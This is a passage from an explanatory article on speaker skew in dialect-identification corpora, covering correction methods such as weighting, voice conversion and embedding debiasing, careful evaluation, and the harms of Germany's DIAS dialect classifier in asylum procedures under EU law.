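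*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) has more specific questions for builders, including how they defined each dialect group, how many speakers and hours it has, and whether they made all the recordings with the same equipment. The researchers reviewed 220 speech data sets and found that fewer than 10% were balanced by age and gender. They warn against demanding balance in every data set, because this would penalise people who record small languages.

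Reporting who the speakers are takes much less work than recording a balanced group, but corpus builders often don't do that either. *Right the docs* (2023) compares the documentation of nine voice data sets. One gave the speakers' ages, and none gave their schooling or the distribution of dialects.

For a dialect corpus, the errors described in earlier sections suggest a minimum, which builders should report separately for each dialect:

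| Item | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Number of speakers, and hours from each | How uncertain the score for this dialect is |
| Age | Whether some ages are missing, and whether age could be a shortcut |
| Sex | Whether sex could be a shortcut |
| Schooling | How closely the speakers resemble the target population |
| Mobility: where speakers grew up and how long they lived elsewhere | Whether the label is plausible and how much levelling to expect |
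| Recruitment route, with any selection rule | Whether the builders chose this kind of speaker or merely found them |
| Recording device and place | Whether a classifier could recognise the equipment instead of the dialect |

Totals for the whole corpus are not enough, because they can hide a difference in age between the dialects.

A small corpus can be simple to document. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025), Blaschke, Winkler and Plank published a data statement with their recordings of German and Bavarian commands for virtual assistants. One person who speaks both natively recorded all of them under the same conditions, so no program can tell the two varieties apart by voice or microphone. Readers can tell from this that the recordings can't show how well a program works for other Bavarian speakers.

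Larger collections can document their speakers only if people answer the questions. In *Pashto Common Voice* (2026), a collection from volunteers, 98% of speakers did not give their gender, so nobody can use it to compare men and women. Full answers can identify a speaker, since a village may have only one 82-year-old former teacher. Builders can reduce this risk by publishing age in five-year bands and the district instead of the village, and by giving exact details only to researchers who agree to protect them.

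## Can a skewed corpus be corrected after the recording is done?

Researchers can correct some effects of a skewed corpus, but no method can supply speech from people who were never recorded. Weighting the data can rebalance groups already in the corpus. Changing the audio or the embeddings can make a classifier rely less on individual voices, though the gains have been large in some tests and close to zero in others.

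### Weighting the speakers

Survey researchers often correct a skewed sample by letting some people count for more than others:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the corpus

Suppose a corpus has 19 older speakers and one younger one, but older people make up 20% of the target population and younger people 80%. Each older speaker gets a weight of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the younger speaker gets 0.80/0.05, or 16. The one younger speaker then accounts for 80% of the weighted average.

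The result now depends almost entirely on one person. If a classifier is right on 85% of the older speakers' clips and 90% of hers, the weighted accuracy is 89%. If it is right on only half of hers, the figure drops to 57%. A standard formula shows how much information is left:

effective number of speakers = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the formula gives 20²/256.8, or about 1.6 speakers. A 20-person corpus with 15 older and five younger speakers would give about 7.7.

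If a corpus has no younger speakers, their share of it is zero and no weight can be calculated for them. A researcher could let the youngest people in the corpus, perhaps in their sixties, stand in for everyone younger. But that assumes they talk like 25-year-olds, which dialectologists doubt.

The number of groups also grows quickly. Two age groups, two levels of schooling and four dialects make 16 combinations, and the Turkish corpus has only 16 speakers. Testing a classifier on one younger speaker from Trabzon doesn't show how well it works on younger people from Ankara.

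Researchers can use the same weights in training, so that errors on some speakers' clips count for more. In the example, an error on the younger speaker's clip would count 76 times as much as one on an older speaker's clip. Memorising her voice may be the easiest way for the classifier to reduce such errors.

Oversampling the smaller dialects, as Isam and Hassani did for Sorani, changes how often each dialect occurs in training but not who speaks it. If a dialect's four speakers are all over 70, copying their clips adds no younger speakers. Kuparinen made a similar correction by giving extra weight to errors on small dialects, but the classifier was still right on only a third of the clips from Finnish speakers it hadn't been trained on.

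### Changing the voices

To keep a classifier from learning voices instead of dialects, researchers can add altered copies of the training clips with the same dialect labels. They may change the pitch, add background noise or echo, or remove some frequencies. Voice conversion alters the clip more, replacing the speaker's voice with another person's.

One common method is nearest-neighbour conversion. A speech model turns each short slice of the original clip into an embedding. A program then finds the few most similar embeddings in recordings of the target speaker and uses them to replace the original one. Another program turns the new sequence of embeddings back into sound. The method needs no transcripts, which suits dialects that have no standard spelling.

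#### Large gains in Arabic

Abdullah, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Conversion Improves Cross-Domain Robustness for Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification*, trained classifiers on about 54 hours of Al Jazeera television to label speech as Modern Standard Arabic or one of four regional dialect groups. They tested the classifiers on more Al Jazeera speech and on about 12 hours from radio, TEDx talks, television dramas and theatre. They did not alter any test clips.

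| Training clips | Amount of training data | Accuracy, same television source | Accuracy, average of four other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1× | 75.9% | 60.2% |
| With pitch shifts | 2× | 80.6% | 66.6% |
| With added noise | 2× | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| With four kinds of alteration | 5× | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| With one converted voice | 2× | 82.2% | 72.7% |
| With four converted voices | 5× | 85.3% | 80.7% |

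Every alteration to the clips improved accuracy, especially on the unfamiliar sources. On those sources, training with four converted voices gave accuracy about ten percentage points higher than training with four other alterations, although the two training sets were the same size. The gain over training on the original clips was about 20 points, which Abdullah and colleagues report as 34% because they divide it by the starting accuracy.

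To find out why conversion helps, they also trained on converted clips alone. In one version, all the dialects shared the same 12 voices, and accuracy was 83% on television and 77% on the other sources. In the other, each dialect had 12 voices of its own, and accuracy fell to 27% and 24%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The words and the conversion method were the same in both versions, so the link between voice and dialect must account for nearly all of the difference.

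A second Arabic study, *Saarland-Groningen at NADI 2025 Shared Task* (Abdullah, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025), supports this finding. Voice conversion with four voices raised accuracy on eight national dialects from 69% to 76%, on recordings from a source not used in training. Two researchers worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

#### Little gain in Finnish and Norwegian

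Kuparinen followed the Arabic set-up closely, using the same conversion method, but got very different results. The target voices came from other dialect recordings in each language, and all the scores are for new speakers.

| Training clips | Finnish accuracy | Finnish macro F1 | Norwegian accuracy | Norwegian macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 33.4% | 0.24 | 64.5% | 0.50 |
| With pitch shifts and noise | 32.9% | 0.28 | 65.0% | 0.52 |
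| With one converted voice | 26.9% | 0.21 | 65.3% | 0.51 |
| With four converted voices | 38.1% | 0.30 | 62.9% | 0.49 |

Using four converted voices gave the best score for Finnish but the worst for Norwegian. Using one gave the worst score for Finnish and, by a very small margin, the highest accuracy for Norwegian. The Finnish test had about ten people, so differences of this size, in opposite directions for the two languages, look more like chance than an effect of the method.

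None of these changes helped the Finnish classifier as much as switching to automatic transcripts did. Adding altered clips to the training data of the speech recogniser that produced the transcripts raised the macro F1 only from 0.48 to about 0.50.

#### Small gains in German

In *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion*, Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues (2025) used 574 German speakers in three age groups, who each translated the same 40 Standard German sentences into their own dialect. The classifier chose among 20 dialects. The researchers tested each version on 250 random splits of the speakers, with no speaker in both the training and test sets. The scores are average F1 across dialects, weighted by dialect size.

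| Speakers in training and test | Number of speakers | Original clips | With one converted voice | With converted voice, gaps and blanked frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–23 | 139 | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| Aged 45–55 | 237 | 0.348 | 0.376 | 0.391 |
| Aged 65 and over | 198 | 0.321 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| All three groups | 574 | 0.404 | 0.412 | 0.420 |

Voice conversion worked significantly better than the simpler alterations within each age group, but not when all ages were combined. Even the significant results deserve some caution, because the test treats the 250 divisions as independent samples, although they all reshuffle the same speakers. The results show that the gain is stable within this corpus, but not that it would be the same for other speakers.

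Real recordings of more people helped much more than converted ones. The three separate classifiers had an average F1 of roughly 0.29, and the classifier trained on everyone reached 0.40. The best combination of alterations raised any of the scores by at most 0.045.

The young men were the hardest to classify, even for a classifier trained only on young men. Dialect levelling would explain this, but so might the smaller number of speakers. Fischbach and colleagues give only one score for the pooled classifier, so the table doesn't show whether the older men's recordings helped it classify the young men.

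#### Why the results differ

Kuparinen calls the lack of improvement surprising and suggests it may have occurred because the Finnish and Norwegian classifiers had to choose among eight or nine dialects instead of five, or because the recordings were older and perhaps of uneven quality.

The Arabic classes may also be easier to separate. Abdullah and colleagues say that sorting Arabic speech into broad regions is almost trivial for native speakers who know several dialects from the media. The two people who labelled the new recordings never disagreed about the region of a dialect clip. A classifier that stops relying on voices therefore has plenty of other evidence to use in Arabic, while neighbouring Finnish dialects may offer less.

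Another possible reason is how the researchers trained the classifiers. In the Arabic studies, they retrained a whole speech model, which could then learn representations that ignore the voice. In the Finnish, Norwegian and German studies, they kept the speech model fixed and trained only a small classifier on its embeddings. If those embeddings mix voice and dialect, a small classifier has limited ability to separate them. This explanation fits all the results, but the studies also differ in language, number of dialects and type of recording, so confirming it would require testing both kinds of training on one corpus.

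Altered audio was not decisive in the 2026 Arabic competition either. According to Sullivan and colleagues, teams that used it finished fourth, sixth and seventh out of twelve. The winner reported no such alterations but trained on 265 hours of speech from eight collections.

### What voice conversion leaves unchanged

Voice conversion mainly changes timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same thing at the same pitch. When Fischbach and colleagues converted their German clips, the average pitch stayed at about 118 hertz, and the melody and rhythm of the sentences hardly changed. The average first formant rose from 536 to 624 hertz, and the third formant varied less than half as much as before. In a plot of the embeddings, the original clips clustered by speaker and age group, but the converted ones did not.

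A classifier could still use any sign of age that conversion keeps, such as slow speech or long pauses.

Voice conversion also leaves the words and grammar unchanged. If researchers convert a recording of an 80-year-old farmer into the voice of a 25-year-old, the young voice still uses the farmer's old verb ending, his words for tools and his traditional vowels. Few 25-year-olds talk like that, so researchers can't use the clip to train the classifier on young people's speech or to test whether it works for them. When Fischbach and colleagues gave each age group a target voice of its own age, the scores were no better than with one middle-aged voice for everyone.

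Voice conversion can also damage the dialect features it is supposed to keep. Hamed, Arigala and colleagues (2026) tested six conversion systems on Arabic in *EZ-AR-VC*. One of them, EZ-VC, produced natural-sounding speech with a heavy accent because it distorted sounds that are rare in its training languages, including consonants made at the back of the mouth or in the throat.

Nearest-neighbour conversion kept the pronunciation best of the six systems. Ten listeners rated how native each system's output sounded, giving nearest-neighbour conversion 4.6 out of 5 and EZ-VC 3.8. EZ-VC scored 4.7 after Hamed and colleagues retrained it on about 6,000 hours of Arabic, English and French. A system that works well for one language may therefore remove dialect differences in another, so researchers need to check each language separately.

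Nearest-neighbour conversion could lose dialect features because it can only build the new clip from sounds in the target speaker's recordings. If that person speaks the standard language and never uses a certain dialect vowel, the program has to pick the closest vowel available. Abdullah and colleagues used about a minute of audiobook speech for each target voice and found that the converted clips kept the relevant dialect cues. But a minute of standard speech may not be enough for dialects that differ in small details of pronunciation.

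### Removing traits from embeddings

Instead of changing the recordings, researchers can try to remove information about the speaker from the embeddings.

#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, two small programs work from the same embedding. One predicts the dialect. The other, the adversary, predicts the trait that researchers want to remove, such as the speaker's age. The adversary learns to predict age as well as it can, while the model that produces the embedding learns to reduce

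dialect error − λ × adversary's error

so it gains by making the dialect easy to predict and the age hard. The number λ sets how much the second aim matters. Programmers usually implement this with gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's corrections before they reach the model. Avram and colleagues used this kind of training in their Romanian experiments, with mixed results.

*SISER* (2026), a study of recognising emotions from speech, describes two weaknesses of the usual method. First, it rewards the model whenever the adversary fails, even if the embedding still contains enough information to tell speakers apart, as when the adversary always mistakes speaker 1 for speaker 2. The researchers instead train the model until the adversary gives every speaker the same probability, which would be 1/16 in a corpus of 16 people. Second, a very simple adversary can miss information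 that a more complex program could find, so they use a stronger one.

A further difficulty is that each speaker in a dialect corpus has only one dialect label, so identifying the speaker also identifies the dialect. An embedding with no information about the speaker would therefore have none about the dialect. Emotion recognition has less of this problem, because the same person can sound angry in one clip and happy in another.

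*Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) covers the detection of computer-generated speech, a case closer to dialects. When the real and fake clips come from different people, a detector can learn to recognize the voices, so it scores almost perfectly on the same data set but fails on new speakers. For dialects, a sensible compromise would be an adversary that only has to tell apart speakers of the same dialect. The model could then remove information about individual voices while keeping information about the dialect.

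Removing age information carries a similar risk. In the earlier example, 80% of dialect A speakers and 20% of dialect B speakers were old, so anyone who knows a speaker's dialect can guess their age group correctly 80% of the time. Adversarial training would therefore push the model to remove dialect information as well.

The risk remains even if the ages match, because some dialect features are more common among older people. Suppose again that 90% of older speakers of dialect A use an old verb ending, but only 30% of the young ones do. With equal numbers of old and young speakers, three out of four A speakers who use the ending are old. The ending is good evidence of both dialect A and age, so a model trained to hide age may discard it.

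#### Contrastive training

In contrastive training, a model learns to give similar embeddings to paired clips and different embeddings to unpaired ones, so the choice of pairs determines which differences it learns to ignore. Olijslager and colleagues paired two altered copies of the same clip, with different cuts, noise and loudness. Their model therefore learned to ignore those differences, but the pairing did not train it to ignore the speaker's sex or age.

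A dialect researcher could pair older and younger speakers of the same dialect so that the model would learn what they have in common. This requires recordings of younger speakers of every dialect. Pairing each clip with a voice-converted copy requires only the existing recordings, but it would teach the model to ignore differences in voice, not differences in speech between generations.

Olijslager and colleagues added adversarial training to their model. This reduced the information about sex in the embeddings but had little effect on age and accent, and it made the embeddings worse at recognising speakers. They also tried splitting the embedding into one part for sex, age and accent and another for everything else. This removed more of the information but made speaker recognition much worse. Age is the trait that matters most for many dialect corpora, so these results are discouraging,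 although very few of the speakers were old.

#### Removing a single direction

Researchers can also correct the embeddings without retraining the model. In *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied programs that identify which language a person is speaking. These programs often mistake English with a foreign accent for the speaker's first language. The largest of the five they tested recognised only 14% of clips of Indian speakers' English as English.

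The researchers first trained a simple classifier to separate native English from native speech in the speakers' first languages. Its weights define a direction, written û, that runs from one group to the other. They then removed from each embedding x the part that lies along this direction:

x′ = x − (û · x) û

For example, if x is (2, 1) and û is (0.6, 0.8), then û · x is 2 and the corrected embedding is (0.8, −0.6). A real embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

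Recognition of the Indian speakers' English rose by 51 to 71 percentage points, depending on the program. It rose by 17 to 24 points on a second collection, with weaker accents, and hardly changed on a third, which the programs already handled well. Recognition of native speech stayed almost the same. Removing random directions had no effect, so the improvement came from removing that particular direction, which Kim and colleagues found without using any recordings of accented English.

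Researchers could try the same with age, by finding the direction that separates old voices from young ones. If they compared old and young speakers of the same dialect, the direction would probably also include old dialect features, and removing it would remove those too. They might avoid this by comparing old and young speakers of the standard language, who differ less in dialect. But a single direction may not be enough for age, which Olijslager and colleagues found to be encoded in a more complex way than sex. None of these studies tested the idea on a dialect classifier.

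### Checking whether a correction worked

A correction can appear to work for the wrong reasons, so how researchers test it matters as much as the correction itself. They can use the same testing routine for any of these corrections, without making new recordings.

Researchers start by dividing the speakers, not the clips, into groups called folds. The 16 speakers of the Turkish corpus could form four folds, each with one speaker per dialect. Researchers would then train the classifier on 12 speakers and test it on the other four, repeating this until every speaker has been in the test once. The German study uses the same idea more thoroughly, with 250 divisions.

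To maintain this division, researchers should weight, copy or convert only the training clips. They should also choose settings using speakers who are not in the test set, preferably in another kind of recording. The team that finished fourth in the 2026 Arabic competition chose between versions of its classifier by testing them on collections it had not trained on.

Researchers can match speakers' ages across dialects. Suppose dialect A has ten older and two younger speakers, and dialect B has six of each. Using six older and two younger speakers from each dialect prevents the classifier from using age as a clue to dialect, but leaves out eight of the 24 speakers. Researchers can repeat this with different random selections so that every speaker is included at least once. If a classifier trained on matched speakers does better on new speakers than one trained on 16 unmatched speakers, the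 unmatched one was probably using age.

Researchers can check a correction by calculating accuracy for each speaker and averaging it separately for each combination of dialect and age group, and for schooling if the corpus records it. A correction can raise the overall score while making the result worse for a small group, which shows up only in the separate averages.

Finally, researchers calculate the uncertainty over speakers instead of clips. One way is to use the bootstrap. They draw speakers at random from the test results, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the accuracy. They repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When there are few speakers, the interval is somewhat too narrow, by about 13% with four speakers per dialect.

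If individual speakers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 10 points for the whole corpus of 16 speakers and about 30 points for a single dialect with four speakers.

Comparing a classifier before and after a correction takes fewer speakers, because researchers can test both versions on the same people and measure the change for each one. If those changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and there are ten test speakers, about as many as in the Finnish test, the margin of error for the average change is about 7 points. A gain like the 4.7 points from four converted voices could then be due to chance. With 40 speakers, the margin would be about 3 points, and the same gain would be fairly convincing.

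## What harm can a skewed dialect classifier do?

The harm depends on what people do with the label. If a telephone service sends a caller to the wrong speech recogniser, the caller may have to repeat a sentence. If a label makes an asylum office suspect that an applicant has lied about their country of origin, the applicant may be denied protection from persecution. Germany's asylum office has used a dialect classifier since 2017, and the government's replies to members of parliament give many details of the classifier's training data and results.

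### The German asylum office's classifier

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) calls the program DIAS, short for "dialect identification assistant" in German. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links the program's introduction to the case of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. BAMF began using DIAS in September 2017 and extended it nationwide in April 2018, according to the federal government's reply *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2018).

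Staff can ask an applicant aged 14 or over for a voice sample if the applicant has no valid passport or if staff doubt their papers. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone in their native language for about two minutes. According to Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the software compares the recording with statistical models of each dialect. It partly uses i-vectors, an older kind of embedding developed to recognise individual speakers. It returns percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The software covers five broad groups of Arabic dialects and two varieties of Persian, Farsi and Dari.

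The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, a reply from August 2022, gives the fullest account of the training data. BAMF got most of the recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium, bought some from a crowdsourcing company, and added its own anonymised samples for Arabic. Half of the 13,441 Arabic recordings were Levantine, the group that includes Syrian speech. There were only 614 Dari recordings.

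The government counted recordings rather than speakers and didn't report the speakers' ages or schooling. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether young people or people with little schooling are missing from the training data.

#### Accuracy

In 2018 the German government put the classifier's average success rate at about 85%, with over 90% for Levantine. In 2022 it put the rate at about 80% for 2017 to 2020, and 85% after BAMF retrained the models in 2021. The rate was 73% for the two Persian varieties. By late 2023 the rate for Arabic was 87%, according to the government's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The government has not explained why its two figures covering 2018 differ.

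BAMF tested the program on several hundred expert-checked Arabic recordings that were not in the training data. With 300 recordings, each from a different person, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. For one dialect with 60 recordings, the margin would be about 9 points. The 2018 reply doesn't state whether the test speakers were also in the training data. If they were, this speaker leakage could have raised the score.

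#### Use since 2022

BAMF still uses DIAS, but much less than before. The table gives the figures from the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), a reply dated 20 November.

| Year | First asylum applications | Uses of DIAS | Uses per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 217,774 | 28,595 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 329,120 | 43,231 | 13.1 |
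| 2024 | 229,751 | 5,376 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 113,236 | 2,942 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 56,942 | 2,983 | 5.2 |

In 2024, five branch offices accounted for 86% of the uses, up from 13% the year before. An applicant's chance of having to take the test therefore depended heavily on which office handled the case.

Afghans accounted for 34% of the uses in 2026. BAMF stopped testing Pashto speakers in April 2023 to speed up procedures, so most of these Afghans probably spoke Dari, the variety with the fewest training recordings.

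### Results by nationality

BAMF staff record whether a DIAS report supports what the applicant said about their origin. In the first half of 2022, 24% of reports did not. That share was 3% for Moroccans, 29% for Syrians, 71% for Sudanese and 72% for Yemenis.

These figures are not error rates, because nobody knows which applicants were telling the truth. But it is hard to believe that so many more Sudanese than Moroccans lied. The program has a class for Maghrebi Arabic, which covers Morocco, but none for Sudanese Arabic, so it may label a Sudanese applicant's speech as a neighbouring dialect or as "other dialect".

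Results from individual offices in 2018 are consistent with this. At Eisenhüttenstadt, where 39% of the tested applicants were Sudanese, 61 of 112 reports did not support the applicant. At Heidelberg, where one of 510 tested applicants was Sudanese, 2 of 354 reports did not support the applicant. Differences in how the two offices recorded results could also explain part of this gap.

The Yemeni figure rose from 9% in 2021 to 72% in the first half of 2022. According to the government, the retrained program's overall accuracy improved over roughly the same period. One possible explanation is that the retraining improved results for the larger groups but worsened them for Yemenis. The government doesn't explain the rise and warns that staff enter these results by hand.

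The best evidence of harm from a skewed choice of speakers in DIAS concerns missing dialects. There is no comparable evidence about age or schooling.

### How many truthful applicants come under suspicion

A classifier may support fewer truthful applicants if its training data left out their age group. Suppose 1,000 applicants take a test like DIAS and 900 of them state their origin truthfully. The classifier supports 85% of the truthful applicants, or 765 people, and casts doubt on 85 of the 100 false claims. If all the applicants belonged to an age group missing from the training data, and the classifier supported only 65% of the truthful ones, it would support 585 of them, 180 fewer.

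| | Age group in the training data | Age group missing |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful applicants supported | 765 | 585 |
| Truthful applicants wrongly doubted | 135 | 315 |
| False claims doubted | 85 | 85 |
| Truthful share of all doubted applicants | 61% | 79% |

Because only 10% of applicants make false claims, most unfavourable reports concern truthful people, even with the better classifier. An unfavourable report raises the probability that a claim is false from 10% to 39% in the first case, but only to 21% in the second. An official who knows only the average accuracy would give both reports the same weight.

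In practice, the missing group would be mixed in with everyone else. If it makes up a fifth of the 900 truthful applicants, the classifier wrongly doubts 63 of these 180 people and 108 of the other 720. It still supports 81% of truthful applicants overall, only slightly below 85%, but the missing group receives 37% of the wrongful doubts.

The 20-point gap is an assumption. The 85% only roughly approximates the share of truthful applicants the classifier would support, because a wrong dialect label can fit an applicant's story if people in their country speak several dialects, and a correct one can conflict with it if the applicant grew up abroad.

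### What happens after an unfavourable report

An unfavourable report does not automatically lead to a rejection. The government says that DIAS can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's account, and that staff are not bound by its results but use them to prepare specific questions for the hearing. If those questions resolved nine out of ten wrongful doubts, about 14 truthful applicants would remain under suspicion in the first case above and about 32 in the second.

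The program may also help people who fled without papers. In the first half of 2023, 81% of its reports supported the applicant.

Human review protects applicants only if officials have other evidence and know when to distrust the program. In 2018 the German government wrote that, apart from the applicant's own statements, dialect is often the only indication of origin. For these applicants, "one clue among several" may be one of only two. BAMF's internal instructions, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, describe the analysis as support for verifying or falsifying the country of origin, which is a stronger claim than the government makes in parliament.

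Beck reports that BAMF can't state how much weight the result carries in decisions and doesn't properly train its staff in the program's limits. She also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In 2018 the government told parliament that it did not know how many unfavourable results had led to rejections, so nobody can calculate from its figures how often DIAS has changed an outcome.

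#### Comparison with human analysts

BAMF can commission a separate report from an outside language expert if doubts remain after the hearing. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, BAMF (2022) explained that these experts receive a new recording of about 30 minutes, and that linguists do not recheck the DIAS results. According to the government, such reports are exceptional, and BAMF doesn't count them.

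A fair assessment of DIAS would compare its errors with those of human analysts on the same speakers. If analysts wrongly doubted 20% of the 900 truthful applicants in the example, they would doubt 180. The classifier wrongly flags 135 when it has training data for the applicants' age group and 315 when it does not. The program could then be better than the analysts on average but worse for the age group missing from its training data. The government's 2022 reply gives recognition rates for the program but no error rate for analysts.

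Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, told AlgorithmWatch that drawing clear lines between spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* also reports that the campaign group European Digital Rights wants a ban on such tools.

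Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, judges the office's digital tools to be expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful. DIAS cost about €3.8 million from 2017 to 2021.

BAMF refused to release its assessment of the program's data-protection risks, arguing that applicants could use the details to practise a more favourable way of speaking. That argument is reasonable for the features the program measures, but weak for the ages of the training speakers and the accuracy for each age group, which would not help anyone imitate a dialect. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results had not been published by June 2026.

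### The law in the European Union

The German Asylum Act allows BAMF to record applicants' speech in order to establish where they come from. Because EU law also governs asylum procedures, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies. Beck sees three problems under the Charter:

- **Data protection:** the law requires fair processing, but BAMF last checked the quality of the training data properly in 2023.
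- **Discrimination:** the program is less reliable for people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries.
- **Effective remedy:** applicants can dispute a result at the hearing, but they can't find out how the program reached it.

The Charter prohibits discrimination based on age and language, so a classifier that worked worse for one generation could face the same objection. No court case about DIAS was pending in June 2026.

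The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 prohibits systems that infer a person's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data, but the list does not mention regional origin, and the Act does not ban dialect classifiers. It classifies systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must use training data that sufficiently represents the people the system is meant to work on, which comes close to legally requiring them to avoid the sampling problems of many dialect corpora.

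These duties do not yet apply. Credit scoring will count as high-risk from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's trade-press report *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). Asylum systems are on the same list, so the same date should apply to them. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and it exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task. BAMF might argue that DIAS is exempt because it is only a source of questions for the hearing. That argument might fail because the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

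Germany may expand its use of AI in asylum cases. Köver and Biselli's *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (2026) describes a government bill that parliament was still debating in late November. The bill would let migration authorities train and test AI systems on applicants' personal data, including biometric data. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that experts at a parliamentary hearing warned of discrimination and of machines repeating the authorities' past mistakes.

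The bill could both help and harm a dialect classifier. Applicants' recordings match the target population more closely than purchased ones do, in both age and dialect, but someone has to label them. If BAMF took the labels from past decisions that DIAS had influenced, the next version would be trained on DIAS's old errors as if they were correct.

### Other authorities and proposed uses

By 2022 BAMF was discussing and testing cooperation on language analysis with Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. It had demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but had not given it to any other country. The pilot cooperation was about exchanging recordings, and BAMF sent some anonymised samples to the Netherlands for linguists to check. According to Beck, Germany was still the only country actively using such a tool in June 2026.

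Researchers have suggested other uses by the state. *A comprehensive Turkish accent/dialect recognition system using acoustic perceptual formants* (2022), a study of Turkish vowels, names real-time surveillance of speakers' regional origin or ethnicity as a main application of accent recognition. Its speakers were university students, so a surveillance system trained on their recordings would probably do worst on older people with little schooling. *A Deep Learning based Approach for Identifying Spoken languages in Turkey* (Ertekin and Erdem, 2026) mentions uses in criminal investigations, immigration and national security, but its program distinguishes six languages, not dialects.

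People under surveillance would lack the safeguards, however weak, that asylum applicants have. An applicant knows about the recording and can answer questions about it, but if a program labels someone's phone call, that person may never find out.

Using a dialect classifier to route callers to a suitable speech recogniser is much less risky. A wrong choice can still matter, since the Irish experiments showed that a recogniser can make many more errors on a dialect missing from its training data. But callers usually notice when the system gets their words wrong, and the service can switch them to a general recogniser or a human operator.

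### Sorting recordings for the next corpus

Dialect classifiers also help to build the corpora that researchers use to train speech recognisers. A program collects thousands of hours of online speech, and the classifier labels each clip by dialect. A wrong label harms nobody directly, but a skew in the classifier can carry over into the new corpus.

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dialect clips from older and younger people. A classifier trained on older speakers accepts 80% of the older people's clips but only 40% of the younger people's, because younger people's speech has levelled and gets a low score for every dialect. Two thirds of the accepted clips then come from older people. A speech recogniser trained on the accepted clips has fewer examples of younger people's speech to learn from, and a new dialect classifier trained on them may reject even more clips from younger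 people.

This effect is an inference, and no study seems to have measured it by age. Sullivan and colleagues tested Arabic classifiers for use in such collections but give no ages for their speakers. Their classifier's label matched the country of the video for only 27% of the Arabic clips, so a strict filter that kept only the matching clips would have discarded almost three quarters.

They also found little benefit in keeping only the clips the classifier was most confident about. They divided the clips into three groups by the classifier's top score for each clip and trained new classifiers on each group. On the television dramas, the highest-scoring group led to an F1 of 0.45 and the lowest-scoring group to 0.43. When they continued training an existing classifier instead, the order reversed, with 0.40 for the highest-scoring group and 0.43 for the lowest. Keeping low-scoring clips may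 therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and it would retain more of the speech that a skewed classifier tends to reject. Researchers could also ask native speakers to listen to a random sample of the rejected clips and estimate how many are in dialect and how old the speakers sound.
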